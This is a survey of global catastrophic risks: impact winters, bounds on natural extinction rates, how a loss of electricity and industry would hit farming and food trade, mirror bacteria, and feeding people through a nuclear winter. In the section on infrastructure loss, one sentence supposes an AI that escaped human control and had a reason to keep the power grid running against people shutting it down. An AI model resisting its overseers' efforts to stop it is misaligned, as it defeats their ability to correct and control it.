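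The effect of an impact also depends on the climate beforehand. *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth* simulated 200 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide entering the air, somewhat more than the new estimate for Chicxulub. Ice spread over the whole planet when the simulation started from the climate of the last ice age, but not when it started from the climate just before the industrial age. A similar impact today would therefore probably cool the planet only temporarily.

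Smaller impacts are much less dangerous. *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions* models an asteroid about half a kilometre wide that throws up to 400 Tg of dust into the air. At worst, plant growth falls by about 36% on land and 25% at sea, but growth on land is above normal again within two years.

### What humanity's long survival implies

If natural disasters often wiped out species like ours, we probably wouldn't still be here. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turn this into a number. Suppose the risk of extinction from natural causes is the same every year, at a rate *μ*. The chance of lasting *t* years is then

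*e*^(−*μt*).

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" uses our species' survival for 200,000 years to limit the plausible yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. At a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, a species would have only a 10% chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is probably lower. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance would be about one in a million, so the paper all but rules out a risk that high.

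| Record of survival | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of lasting so long | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The often-quoted figure of 1 in 870,000 comes from the longer record. That means counting our ancestors' survival as our own, although several other human species died out. The typical human species lasted about 600,000 to a million years.

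Only survivors can make this estimate, so humanity's long record might just be luck. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' simplest model, however, correcting for this bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. They argue that if extinction were common, most survivors would have developed science early and would look back on a short history. The correction fails only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to appear. The researchers find that implausible, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

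Other evidence is consistent with the limits. Asteroids at least 5 km wide hit the Earth about once in 6 million years. Eruptions of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres may happen every 17,000 years, about five times as often as the limit of 1 in 87,000 allows for extinctions, so most of them probably do not cause human extinction. Baum lists four eruptions of about that size or larger in the past 100,000 years, including Toba.

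### Modern weaknesses and new dangers

Baum objects that humanity's long record of survival comes from when humans were scattered foragers, so it is weak evidence about a civilisation that depends on power grids and world trade. The kind of solar storm that did early humans no harm could now disable electricity networks. A small asteroid exploding in the air might be mistaken for a nuclear attack, and Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which such an explosion prompted some kind of military reaction. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, so its record of survival is much shorter.

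This argument is stronger for collapse than for extinction. To show how modern life could make extinction more likely, Baum imagines a future in which no subsistence farmers remain and people can survive a collapse only by growing their own food. Today many people still grow much of their own food. Humans are also far more numerous than when Toba erupted, live on every continent, and have stored grain. Most survivors of a collapse would be bad at living off the land, but a few who were good at it might be enough to prevent extinction.

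Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that their limits cover only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so the same formula, with the same 10% standard, rules out only a yearly risk above about 1 in 35. The researchers also give an example of how a new danger could exceed the natural limits. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption for illustration, and studies of food after a nuclear war give reason to think the real chance could be lower.

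No AI able to take over the world has existed yet, so humanity's record of surviving one is zero years long, and the formula sets no upper limit on the risk. The risk may still be low, but humanity's long survival of eruptions and asteroids can't show that it is.

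## Can food production fail while the sun still shines?

Food production can fail in full sunlight because modern farms depend on factories, fuel and electricity. A global catastrophic infrastructure loss would take these away and might cut harvests by a third to a half, far less than the worst nuclear winter would. The greater danger is that food would stop reaching people in cities and in countries that import it.

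### What farms take from industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) names four events that could shut down electricity worldwide: an extreme solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks, a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which damage electronics. Electricity matters most because the industries that produce fuel, fertiliser and pesticides all need it. Recovery could be slow, since some of the grid's largest equipment is custom-made and takes one to two years to replace even when industry is working.

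*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how a pandemic could shut down the electricity grid without damaging any equipment. Workers fall ill or stay at home, so small faults in the grid go unrepaired. Power stations eventually shut down to prevent damage, and there aren't enough staff to restart them. Phones, water supplies and oil production then fail, which prevents spare parts from reaching the grid. Denkenberger and colleagues also mention that people might deliberately cut off the world's electricity to stop an AI that had escaped their control. An AI that still needed the grid would have a reason to keep it running.

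Farms would run short of some supplies much sooner than others. The table gives the assumptions that Moersdorf and colleagues make.

| Input | What is left when industry stops |
|---|---|
| Irrigation with electric or diesel pumps | Nothing |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | About a tenth of normal use in the first year, then none |
| Pesticides | About a tenth of normal use in the first year, then none |
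| Fuel for tractors and harvesters | Enough for about a year |
| Manure | Only what working cattle produce |

Irrigation is the most urgent problem. The 20% or so of farmland that is irrigated produces 40% of the world's food, and much of that land relies on powered pumps.

Farms use oil products equivalent to about 111 million tonnes of oil a year. The world's tanks hold diesel equivalent to about 147 million tonnes, which would last farms about 16 months if nobody else used any. Moersdorf and colleagues reserve the petrol for essential transport, but most heavy lorries also run on diesel, so farms might run out sooner.

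Once the fuel was gone, cattle would have to pull the ploughs. Moersdorf and colleagues assume one animal for every five hectares. The world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would then need about 300 million animals, or a fifth of all the cattle alive in 2014. There are enough cattle, but most were bred for meat or milk, and few have ever worn a harness. Each working animal would produce about 40 kg of nitrogen a year in its manure, or 8 kg per hectare, a small fraction of what farmers in rich countries now put on wheat.

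### Harvests without industry

To estimate yields, Moersdorf and colleagues divided the world's farmland into squares about 9 km across and compared places that use a lot of fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation and machinery with places that use little. They fitted a formula for each crop:

ln(expected yield) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is an input or a feature of the climate or soil, and each *b* measures how strongly that *x* affects the yield. Because the formula gives the logarithm of the yield, the effects of different inputs multiply. If losing irrigation cut a yield by 40% and losing machinery cut it by 20%, losing both would leave 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the normal harvest.

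The most important input differs between crops. With everything else unchanged, reducing irrigation from its highest level to its lowest cuts maize yields by 40%. The same reduction in machinery cuts soybean yields by 36%, and in nitrogen it cuts wheat yields by 45%. The researchers then estimated yields using the supplies that would remain after industry stopped.

| Crop | Loss in the first year | Loss once stocks are gone |
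|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

Yields fall most in the regions where they are highest. Once stocks are gone, yields fall by almost 48% in North America and Oceania, by 44% in Europe and South America, and by up to 75% in parts of Central Europe. In Africa they fall by only about 26%, because many farmers there already use little fertiliser or machinery.

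Losses of this size would still leave nearly enough food in total. Today's cereal harvest provides about 3,600 kcal a day for each person, so a 48% loss would leave nearly 1,900 kcal. Potatoes, cassava, beans and other crops could bring that to around 2,100 kcal if people ate the grain that now goes to animals and fuel.

The earlier study *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* expected yields to fall to preindustrial levels, about 60% below today's, but still concluded that methods needing no industry could feed everyone several times over. Denkenberger and colleagues put the preindustrial yield at about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare. On 1.5 billion hectares, that would be about 2 billion tonnes, or roughly 2,300 kcal per person per day. This is enough in theory but leaves little for seed or spoilage, so farmers would also have to plant more land or switch to crops that yield more calories,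 such as potatoes and yams.

The true losses would probably be larger than the model estimates. It compares different places, not the same field with and without fertiliser, and places with few inputs also differ in their seeds, soils and farming skills. For rice, it estimates that yields rise by more than 10% without pesticides, and Moersdorf and colleagues suspect poor data is the cause. It also overestimates yields in the least productive areas.

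Seed is the most serious omission. Most maize farmers buy hybrid seed, which is bred to yield very well for a single year, and there may not be enough traditional seed to plant all of today's cropland. Farmers used to tractors would also have to learn to work with animals and hand tools, and people would have to make those tools. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* treats the first year, while machines still have fuel, as the time for these preparations.

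### Getting food to cities

Deliveries could fail long before harvests did. A supermarket needs refrigeration, payment systems, lorries and staff, and each of these needs some of the others. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, modelled electricity, liquid fuel, the internet, transport and workers together. They checked the model against the 2019 blackouts in Venezuela, then simulated two disasters in the United States.

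In one scenario, a cyberattack badly damages the grid, which recovers within weeks or months. People eat much less, but there is probably still enough for everyone if they share it fairly. In the other, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere cuts power to most of the country, and recovery takes a year. That could cause famine. The Venezuelan blackouts were much shorter than a year, so they are a weak test of the second scenario.

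The difference suggests that the speed of repair matters more than the extent of the first blackout. Repairs would be harder in a global failure because there would be no unaffected country to send transformers, fuel or food. The world's food stocks, enough for roughly half a year, could run out before the power came back.

Denkenberger and colleagues also consider transport the main obstacle to feeding everyone. They suggest fitting ships with sails, using animals to pull vehicles, and moving people out of cities to where the food is. They also recommend a network of shortwave radios with protected power supplies, because people would be less likely to panic if they heard there was a plan. Few of these ideas have been tested in practice, and most would be hard to organise without working phones.

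Moersdorf and colleagues mostly leave this problem out. They assume that farmers can still get whatever supplies remain and that food can still reach people to some extent. So the death toll could be very high even if their harvest estimates were right. More than half of the world's people live in towns and cities, and most of them cannot grow enough to live on.

### What happens to trade

About a quarter of the world's food is traded between countries. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models how catastrophes would affect this trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice. It starts from each country's trade in 2022 and assumes that exports fall by the same percentage as yields, so a country that loses 30% of its wheat harvest exports 30% less wheat to every customer.

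The typical country would lose a similar share of its wheat yield from infrastructure loss as from sunlight loss. For infrastructure loss, this comparison uses Moersdorf and colleagues' yield estimates once all stocks are gone. For sunlight loss, it uses the third year after a war between India and Pakistan that puts 37 Tg of soot into the stratosphere.

| Crop | Loss of imports after infrastructure loss | Loss of imports after sunlight loss |
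|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 20–30% in most countries, up to 60% in some | Very uneven, up to 100% |
| Rice | 20–30% in most countries | 30–50% in most countries |
| Maize | Similar everywhere | Most or all in nearly every northern country |
| Soybeans | 20–40% in most countries | Severe, except for countries that buy from Brazil |

Across the four crops, most countries lose 25–50% of their imports when infrastructure fails and 50–100% when sunlight does. If both happen at once, many countries lose 70–100%.

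Losing sunlight reduces trade more because the cold damages harvests most in the big exporting countries. Suppose two countries export equal amounts of wheat. If both lose 40% of their harvest, every customer loses 40% of its imports. If one loses 80% and the other loses nothing, the total loss is the same, but the first country's customers can buy only a fifth as much as before. In the simulation, yields collapse in Canada, the United States and Russia, leaving Australia as the only major wheat exporter. If Australia also stopped exporting, the world wheat trade would effectively end.

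Rice holds up better because India is the leading exporter, uses relatively little industrial input, and stays fairly warm in the simulation. The rice result is therefore optimistic if India is one of the countries at war. Jehn and colleagues found that removing India and Pakistan from trade altogether made little difference to wheat, but neither country is a major wheat exporter.

The assumption that exports fall in step with yields is also too optimistic. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest fell by 30%, the model assumes it would still export 21 tonnes, leaving 49 for its own people. A government that fed its own people first would keep all 70 tonnes and export nothing. The model is too pessimistic in another respect, because it does not let importers find new suppliers, and some would.

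### How export bans spread

Governments often stop food exports before their countries run short. Jehn's *Trade collapse*, an online review of the research, gives three common reasons for a ban: a poor harvest at home, a poor harvest in a country that supplies imports, and bans by neighbours. The third reason means that one ban can lead to another, even where there is plenty of food.

In 2007 and 2008, the world price of rice roughly tripled within months, although the world's harvest had not failed. India restricted exports of ordinary rice to keep prices down at home, and Vietnam and other exporters also held rice back. Importers, especially the Philippines, hurried to buy before supplies ran out. The price began to fall after Japan showed that it was willing to release rice from its reserves.

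Rice was especially vulnerable to export bans because most of it stays in the country where it grows. Suppose exporters normally sell 7% of the world's harvest abroad, then keep back 2% of the harvest. The world has as much rice as before, but importers lose more than a quarter of the rice they import. Each ban may be a sensible way for a government to protect its own people, but together the bans can starve people elsewhere.

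Dependence on a few exporters makes the problem worse. China, the United States, India, Russia and Brazil grow most of the world's wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. Jehn and colleagues found that their trade network weakened slowly when they removed countries at random, but when they started with the most active exporters, it collapsed after they had removed 10–20% of them. The United States matters most because it is a leading exporter of several crops, and many countries that do not trade directly with each other trade through it.

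Ships also must pass through a few narrow straits and canals. Jehn's review cites a study that identified 13 of these chokepoints, including one that carries about a quarter of the world's maize trade. *Resilience Reconsidered* (Chan, Dal Prá and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a limited nuclear war could close some of them and cause widespread famine by cutting off food, fuel, fertiliser and medicine.

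Trade can adapt, though. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many people feared that the world would lose all of Ukraine's wheat. Prices rose, but less than expected. Ukraine sent grain out along European rivers, an international agreement reopened some of the Black Sea route, and the world wheat harvest that year was exceptionally good. In a global disaster, a good harvest elsewhere would be unlikely, and the governments needed to negotiate an agreement might be failing.

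If all trade stopped but harvests stayed normal, about 350 million people would die in Xia and colleagues' model, far fewer than extinction requires. If harvests and transport were also lost, the deaths could number in the billions.

### When one failure causes another

In October 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, published a white paper on such chains of failure, *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*. In it, Nick Ritchie of the University of York argues that food, water, energy, trade, finance and government now depend closely on each other and are built for efficiency, with little spare capacity. Even a limited nuclear war could therefore raise food prices sharply and shut down water and power supplies far from any explosion, just when governments were most needed. *Global Nuclear Effects*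 (2025), an earlier paper in the same series, similarly predicts much wider economic damage than previous estimates suggest.

Ritchie's argument, which draws together existing research on disasters and collapse, helps explain why separate estimates for crops, power and trade can all be too low. Models of one of these problems usually assume that the others stay under control. But a power failure makes a poor harvest harder to move, and when food runs short, fewer people turn up to repair the power lines.

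But failures spread through connections, and families who grow their own food have few. The collapse of the Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean about 3,200 years ago is an imperfect example. Jehn's review describes a network model in which removing the Hittite Empire and the port of Ugarit breaks up trade across the region, much as happened at the time. Cities fell and some states disappeared, but people went on farming there, though far fewer of them depended on trade for food than people do today.

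### Why infrastructure loss would probably not cause extinction

Losing industry could plausibly cause the largest famine in history. Causing extinction would be much harder, because it would also require ending subsistence farming, in which families grow mainly what they eat. Moersdorf and colleagues' results suggest that losing industry would not do this, since the farmers who use the least fertiliser and fuel lose the least output. Many of them would still suffer from violence, disease and the arrival of hungry people from the cities, but the severity would vary between valleys and between islands.

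Denkenberger and colleagues likewise think it unlikely that losing industry would cause human extinction directly. They worry more that survivors might never rebuild an industrial civilisation, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the fuel and metals that were easiest to reach, or because the climate had become less stable. A later eruption or asteroid could then kill people who lacked the means to protect themselves. This route to extinction could take thousands of years or longer, and it would require a second disaster severe enough to kill scattered farmers everywhere.

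People could also try to restore power after a global failure. Repairs might take decades, but a solar storm wouldn't undo them. An adversary could make the loss of industry last by repeatedly destroying whatever people repaired. Even if the loss were permanent, people would return to farming methods that supported hundreds of millions before the industrial age.

### Crop disease

A crop disease can ruin a harvest without disrupting the power supply, and it can reach a subsistence farmer's field as easily as a large commercial one. In the 1840s, a potato disease led to the deaths of about a million people in Ireland, where much of the population ate little besides potatoes. But the disease did not harm the country's grain.

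One disease rarely threatens every staple because most microbes that attack plants are specialised. To infect a plant, a microbe has to get past the plant's defences and feed on its tissues, and the features that let it do this in one species often fail in another. Wheat, rice and maize are all grasses, but soybeans, potatoes and cassava belong to different plant families. Diseases also need suitable weather, and almost any crop is likely to include plants with some resistance. Farmers can replant from those or switch to another crop.

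A lot of food would remain even if the world lost a very large crop. If a disease destroyed all the world's maize, barley, sorghum and other coarse grains, the cereal harvest would fall by about half, but people eat only about 15% of those grains directly. The loss would be a catastrophe, especially in the parts of Africa where maize is the main food, but farmers elsewhere would still have wheat, rice and root crops. Several unrelated diseases would have to spread across the world at once to destroy those crops too, and these diseases would not infect people or fish.

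### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made but which might not have these limits. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses the same form for each of its main kinds of molecule, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite form for each.

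Immune systems detect many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that kill bacteria also rely on molecular shape to infect them. According to Asimov Press's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of the usual molecules, might escape both. The technical report behind the warning describes organisms that could spread around the world, fatally infect people, and drive vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction.

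Growing a different crop would help much less against mirror bacteria than against an ordinary disease, because many plants, animals and people would share the same weakness. Remote farmers might lose their crops and livestock and become infected themselves. Mirror bacteria are therefore one of the few proposed dangers that could cause subsistence farming to fail, although in the worst case infection might kill people before hunger did.

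The likelihood of this is very uncertain. The technical report uses "may" and "possible" hundreds of times. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026) points out that a mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. British scientific advisers have noted that its reversed molecules might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to KZ24 News' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026), a Russian-language news report. It might therefore spread poorly, or harm some species and not others. The scientists who issued the warning argue that nobody should test this by creating one.

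A 2024 estimate put the creation of a mirror bacterium at least a decade away, requiring large investments and major technical advances. The Straits Times reports that progress in synthetic biology and AI is bringing it closer.

Several of the scientists who signed the warning once hoped to create mirror life and now oppose it. Researchers have since met in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to discuss the risks. Wain-Hobson reports in *More tedium to call out* that the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who have long defended other risky research on microbes, concluded in June 2026 that making mirror organisms would fail their test for acceptable experiments. The United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that the consequences could be catastrophic.

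None of these meetings and reports has the force of law. The research organisation RAND urges the United States to work with China and other scientific powers to prevent anyone from making a mirror organism, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026). RAND argues that rules must be in place before the first experiment succeeds, because containment might be impossible afterwards. In October 2026 The Straits Times was still calling for global rules that exempt individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as medicines.

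## How many people could be fed through years of weak sunlight?

In the worst nuclear winter modelled in detail, the world could feed between 15% and 100% of its people, according to *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024). The share depends on what people do with the food they already have, how quickly they start producing food that needs less warmth and light, and whether countries keep trading. Eleven of the twelve researchers belong to ALLFED, which also paid for the work. Most other research on emergency food comes from the same group, so outsiders have checked little of it.

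### Making the worst month as good as possible

Rivers and colleagues start from the war that puts 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, and use Xia and colleagues' estimates of the damage to crops, pasture and fisheries. For each of 120 months, their model adds up crops, meat, milk, fish and stored food, subtracts what is wasted, fed to animals or made into fuel, and compares the rest with a need of 2,100 kcal per person per day.

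The model then looks for the best way to spread the food over time, a method called linear optimisation. It finds the largest share *z* for which

food eaten in month *m* ≥ *z* × food needed in month *m*

holds in every month, without anyone eating food that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a country produces 150% of what it needs in the first year and 30% in the second. If people eat everything as it comes, *z* is 30%. If they save enough of the first year's food, both years reach 90%.

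Rivers and colleagues interpret *z* as the share of people who could eat properly if everyone else got nothing. They calculate it once for the whole world when there is trade, but when there isn't, they calculate it for each country, cap each result at 100%, and take the average weighted by population. Each row of the table adds a measure to the ones above it.

| What people do | Share fed without food trade | Share fed with food trade |
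|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 15% | – |
| Waste less, and later stop using food crops for feed and fuel | 29% | 52% |
| Ration food for the coldest years | 37% | – |
| Put people before animals and fuel from the start | 51% | 69% |
| Produce resilient foods on a huge scale | 68% | 109% |

With the 2020 population of 7.7 billion, 15% is about 1.2 billion people, 51% is 3.9 billion and 68% is 5.2 billion.

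In the second row, fuel plants stop using food crops after six months and farmers stop giving edible crops to animals after a year, because by then grain costs too much. Rivers and colleagues assume that food prices triple and that each doubling in price cuts waste by 64%. Rationing saves stored food, early harvests and preserved meat for later. When people come first, farmers breed only animals that give milk, and animals and fuel plants get edible crops only if that leaves enough for people.

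The 15% figure assumes that each country sets aside enough food for a tenth of its people, then gives livestock and biofuel producers their usual share before anyone else eats. Few governments would let that go on for years, and Rivers and colleagues expect high prices to stop most of this feed and biofuel use. Much of the rise from 15% to 51% therefore comes from dropping an implausible assumption. In some countries, this choice would determine whether there was enough food for everyone. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that Argentina could not feed its own population in this scenario if it kept its meat and biofuel industries going, but could feed almost four times its population if it used the crops as food.

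The model may overestimate how much food is stored. Rivers and colleagues count enough to feed everyone for 12 months, while García Martínez and colleagues give six. The 12-month total includes sugar, oilseeds and vegetable oil, and allows for countries harvesting at different times of year. But Rivers and colleagues also assume that countries would use up the reserve they normally keep in case the next harvest is poor. If countries kept that reserve, rationing would bring the share of people fed to 28% instead of 37%.

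### Why trade makes such a difference

Resilient foods add 17 percentage points without trade and 40 with it. A country with a long tropical coast might grow more seaweed than its people could eat, and without trade the surplus could not feed people elsewhere. Imports could also cover shortages before the new foods arrive. In the model, Nigeria runs short in the first six months because it has small food stores and a late growing season.

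The best case leaves little margin. If resilient foods supplied only three-quarters of what Rivers and colleagues expect, the 109% would fall to about 99%, even with full trade and perfect sharing. Trade would probably shrink when countries needed it most, as it does in the model by Jehn and colleagues.

Rivers and colleagues accept most of this objection and expect most food trade to stop unless governments agree beforehand to keep it going. But they argue that countries are more willing to export when they know they can produce more food, so preparing resilient foods would help protect trade. Australia and Argentina could still have grain to sell, and some countries might send food early in exchange for food later.

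During the Second World War, farmers in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands switched from livestock and cash crops to staples. Rationing improved the diets of the poorest people in Britain. This shows how quickly farmers and governments can adapt, but wartime farmers had normal weather, and Britain kept importing meat.

The model leaves out deaths in the war, fighting, riots, hoarding, migration and economic collapse. It assumes that trade within each country continues and that farms still get seed and fertiliser. Rivers and colleagues therefore call their results a best case and treat the share fed as an upper limit on the share who would survive, especially without trade.

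### Moving crops towards the tropics

The cheapest way to get more food from a cold, dim world is to plant different crops. To study crop relocation, Blouin and colleagues simulated six crops in three nuclear winters. If farmers kept planting as they do now, the worst year's harvest would fall by 23% with 16 Tg of soot, 53% with 47 Tg and 85% with 150 Tg.

The best response depends on how cold it gets. After mild cooling, the world gains most from growing more rice and maize, which need warmth but yield a lot of calories. After the 150 Tg war, farmers would have to plant large areas with hardy crops such as rapeseed. Even the doubled harvest would be only about 30% of normal, enough to save billions of lives but not to prevent a famine.

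Rivers and colleagues assume a smaller gain. If *h* is the share of a country's normal harvest that remains, they raise it to

*h*^0.8

once farmers have switched crops. A harvest of 11% of normal becomes 17%, and a country where nothing grows still gets nothing. They allow ten months before the change has any effect, two for farmers to prepare and eight for the new crops to grow.

This formula depends on a large change in what the world plants. Wheat would expand from 17.5% to 20.7% of food cropland, rapeseed from 2.5% to 7%, and potatoes from 1.7% to 14%. Potatoes are the hardest to expand because farmers grow them from tubers. They typically plant about 2 tonnes per hectare and harvest about 20, so planting eight times the present area would take roughly 80% of a normal year's potatoes while people were going hungry. Farmers might need several seasons to build up that much planting stock.

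Rivers and colleagues acknowledge that a loss of trade could cut off seed supplies, and that farmers do worse with unfamiliar crops. But they also note that hardy crops already grow in tropical highlands, and that people would have a strong reason to trade seed that would feed them later. The Penn State researchers who modelled maize in a nuclear winter recommend storing kits of fast-growing, cold-adapted seed in advance, according to PreventionWeb.

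Tropical farmers would also need to learn how to farm in the cold. *A Transfer of Agricultural Practices from North to Equatorial Regions* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2025) proposes that they copy northern methods, including simple frost protection. Another option is to sow cereals in autumn. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, explains that winter wheat has longer to grow than spring-sown wheat, which helps when the light is weak. In a growth-chamber trial by Blouin and colleagues, wheat ripened in tropical conditions but fell over in temperate ones, which also favours moving crops towards the equator.

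All these figures assume working industry. The model behind the relocated crops gives every field 100 kg of nitrogen per hectare, about what Indian farmers used in 2017. Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025), in *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, look at the same cold without fertiliser or machines. They estimate that farmers who used animals to work existing fields and clear new ones could feed more than half of the world's population by the fourth year. That harvest could help survivors recover, but most of the people it could feed might already have died, because stored food would run out long before then.

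### Seaweed

Seaweed tolerates cold and weak light, and it needs no soil, fresh water or pesticide. In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*, Jehn, Dingal and colleagues (2024) simulated its growth after nuclear wars of different sizes. It grew faster after larger wars because more mixing between surface and deeper water brought up nutrients. They estimate that within 9 to 14 months, tropical farms on a small fraction of the ocean could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand.

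People could not eat that much seaweed. It is hard to digest in large amounts, and it contains so much iodine that Rivers and colleagues limit it to 10% of each person's calories. Most of the rest would have to go to animals or fuel, where it could replace crops that people can eat. The estimate has also fallen since a 2023 conference, where *Seaweed as a resilient food solution in nuclear winter*, by Jehn, Dingal and colleagues, put the potential at 70% of the world's calorie needs.

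A seaweed farm is mostly rope, to which farmers tie small plants. They let the plants grow, cut most of the crop, and use some of it to stock new ropes. Rivers and colleagues assume that the world starts with only 10 km² of suitable farms, because the water around most existing ones would become too cold. They also assume that, after a month's delay, the world builds 63,000 km² of new farms every month. To fill the first month's farms from the initial 10 km², the seaweed would have to double about 13 times, which would take about four months if it doubled every ten days.

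The main constraint would be rope. At that pace, the farms would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times the world's rate of production in 2016. Factories already make enough of the plastic, but they have too few machines to twist it into rope. Drying the harvest in cold, damp air would also be difficult.

Rivers and colleagues cite an area in the South China Sea as evidence that seaweed farming can expand quickly. Farms there grew from 0.13 hectares in 2000 to 1,500 hectares in 2011. In their model, the world builds that area of farms every ten minutes. The seaweed could probably grow fast enough, but nobody has built anything at sea at close to that speed.

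### Greenhouses

A simple greenhouse, made of a frame covered with plastic film, blocks a little light but keeps in warmth, which matters more in a nuclear winter. Rivers and colleagues estimate that the tropics would cool by about 12.5°C outdoors and 9°C under plastic. For a crop that stops growing at 7.2°C, a day at 14°C provides 6.8 degree-days, and a day 3.5°C warmer provides 10.3, about 50% more. They settle on an average gain of 44%.

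They assume that builders start after two months and eventually cover 190 million hectares with greenhouses, or 13% of the world's cropland. In the tropics, where crops would grow outdoors anyway, covering 13% of the fields and getting 44% more from them raises the total harvest by only about 6%. Greenhouses add more food where the crop would otherwise fail completely, if plastic alone keeps the plants warm enough.

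An earlier study found that the world could build even more greenhouses, 250 million hectares in three years. Rivers and colleagues doubt that people would pay for that many, since greenhouse crops cost more than crops from open fields. Builders could also put the first greenhouses where they would earn the most money rather than where people most needed food.

### Sugar from wood

Wood, straw and other plant matter are largely cellulose, long chains of sugar that the human gut cannot break apart. Paper mills already separate cellulose from the rest of the wood, and enzymes can then split the chains into sugar that people can eat. Rivers and colleagues assume that two-thirds of the world's paper mills switch to making sugar, starting after two months. Other studies suggest that output could be large within six months.

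Wood sugar suits the north, where there are many mills and frozen ground would stop most farming. It would also have an advantage over crops, seaweed and greenhouses if the darkness were deeper than Rivers and colleagues model, because trees have already stored the sunlight. But mills need electricity, chemicals, spare parts and enzymes, so wood sugar would be among the first of these foods to fail if industry did. Rivers and colleagues also include protein from gas-fed microbes, which is much more nourishing than sugar but would take longer to produce at scale.

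Without trade, each food adds between 2 and 6 percentage points to the share of people fed, and no single food accounts for most of the increase.

### Vitamins and poverty

People who get enough calories can still become ill if their diet lacks other nutrients. In *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Pham, García Martínez and colleagues (2022) put together diets for three stages of a nuclear winter, each lasting several months, and compared them with official recommendations.

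| Stage | Main foods | Main shortages if all goes well | If one important food is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Stored grain, potatoes, fish, and meat from animals that farmers can no longer feed | Vitamins D and E | Without stored grain: too little essential fat and fibre, and possibly dangerous amounts of protein |
| Second | Mainly potatoes, with some grain, seaweed and meat | Vitamin D | Without seaweed: vitamins D and E, and less food overall |
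| Third | Relocated and greenhouse crops, seaweed, microbial protein, perhaps milk | Vitamin D, with milder shortages of A, E, K and calcium | Without greenhouses: essential fat and vitamin K as well |

Pham and colleagues found that no shortage had to be deadly if people prepared well. Many people already live with too little vitamin D and E, and stored vitamin pills could fill some of the gaps. Boiling seaweed removes much of its iodine. But the diets are for an average adult weighing 62 kg and would leave most men short of energy. The study doesn't cover the needs of infants or pregnant women, and it assumes that countries cooperate and that industry mostly survives.

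The poor would do much worse. In *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Asal, García Martínez and colleagues (2025) looked for the best diets that people in low-income countries could buy for less than a dollar a day, and found none that was balanced. At first, the diets lacked ten nutrients, including vitamin A, vitamin C, calcium, zinc and iodine, and later they also lacked vitamin B12. Seaweed and microbial protein contain many of these, but people could not eat enough of either without a lot of processing. The paper concludes that to prevent widespread starvation, poor countries would need large amounts of food aid, as well as trade, from richer countries that were short of food themselves.

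An earlier ALLFED study shows how much survival would depend on food prices. In *Food Without Sun*, Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues (2019) imagined a five-year winter in which people share information and trade freely but nobody fights, migrates, lends or gives aid. If people had only stored food to eat, about 10% would survive, close to the 900 million whom the world's grain stocks could feed for five years. Dry food would cost about $100 per kilogram, or roughly $50 for a day's calories, so only the rich would survive.

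If new foods were available at $8 per kilogram, about 70% of people would survive, and the world would spend half as much on food. The other 30% would die because they could not afford a day's calories, which would still cost about $4. Feeding them would take cheaper food or someone willing to pay for it. The study's most favourable estimate is that 97% of people would survive.

### A second opinion

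CEARCH, a research group that looks for effective ways to spend charitable money, reviewed the subject in about three weeks of reading and interviews. Its *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* credits ALLFED with transforming the field, but reports a concern that ALLFED may be too pessimistic about how likely food shortages are and too optimistic about its own remedies.

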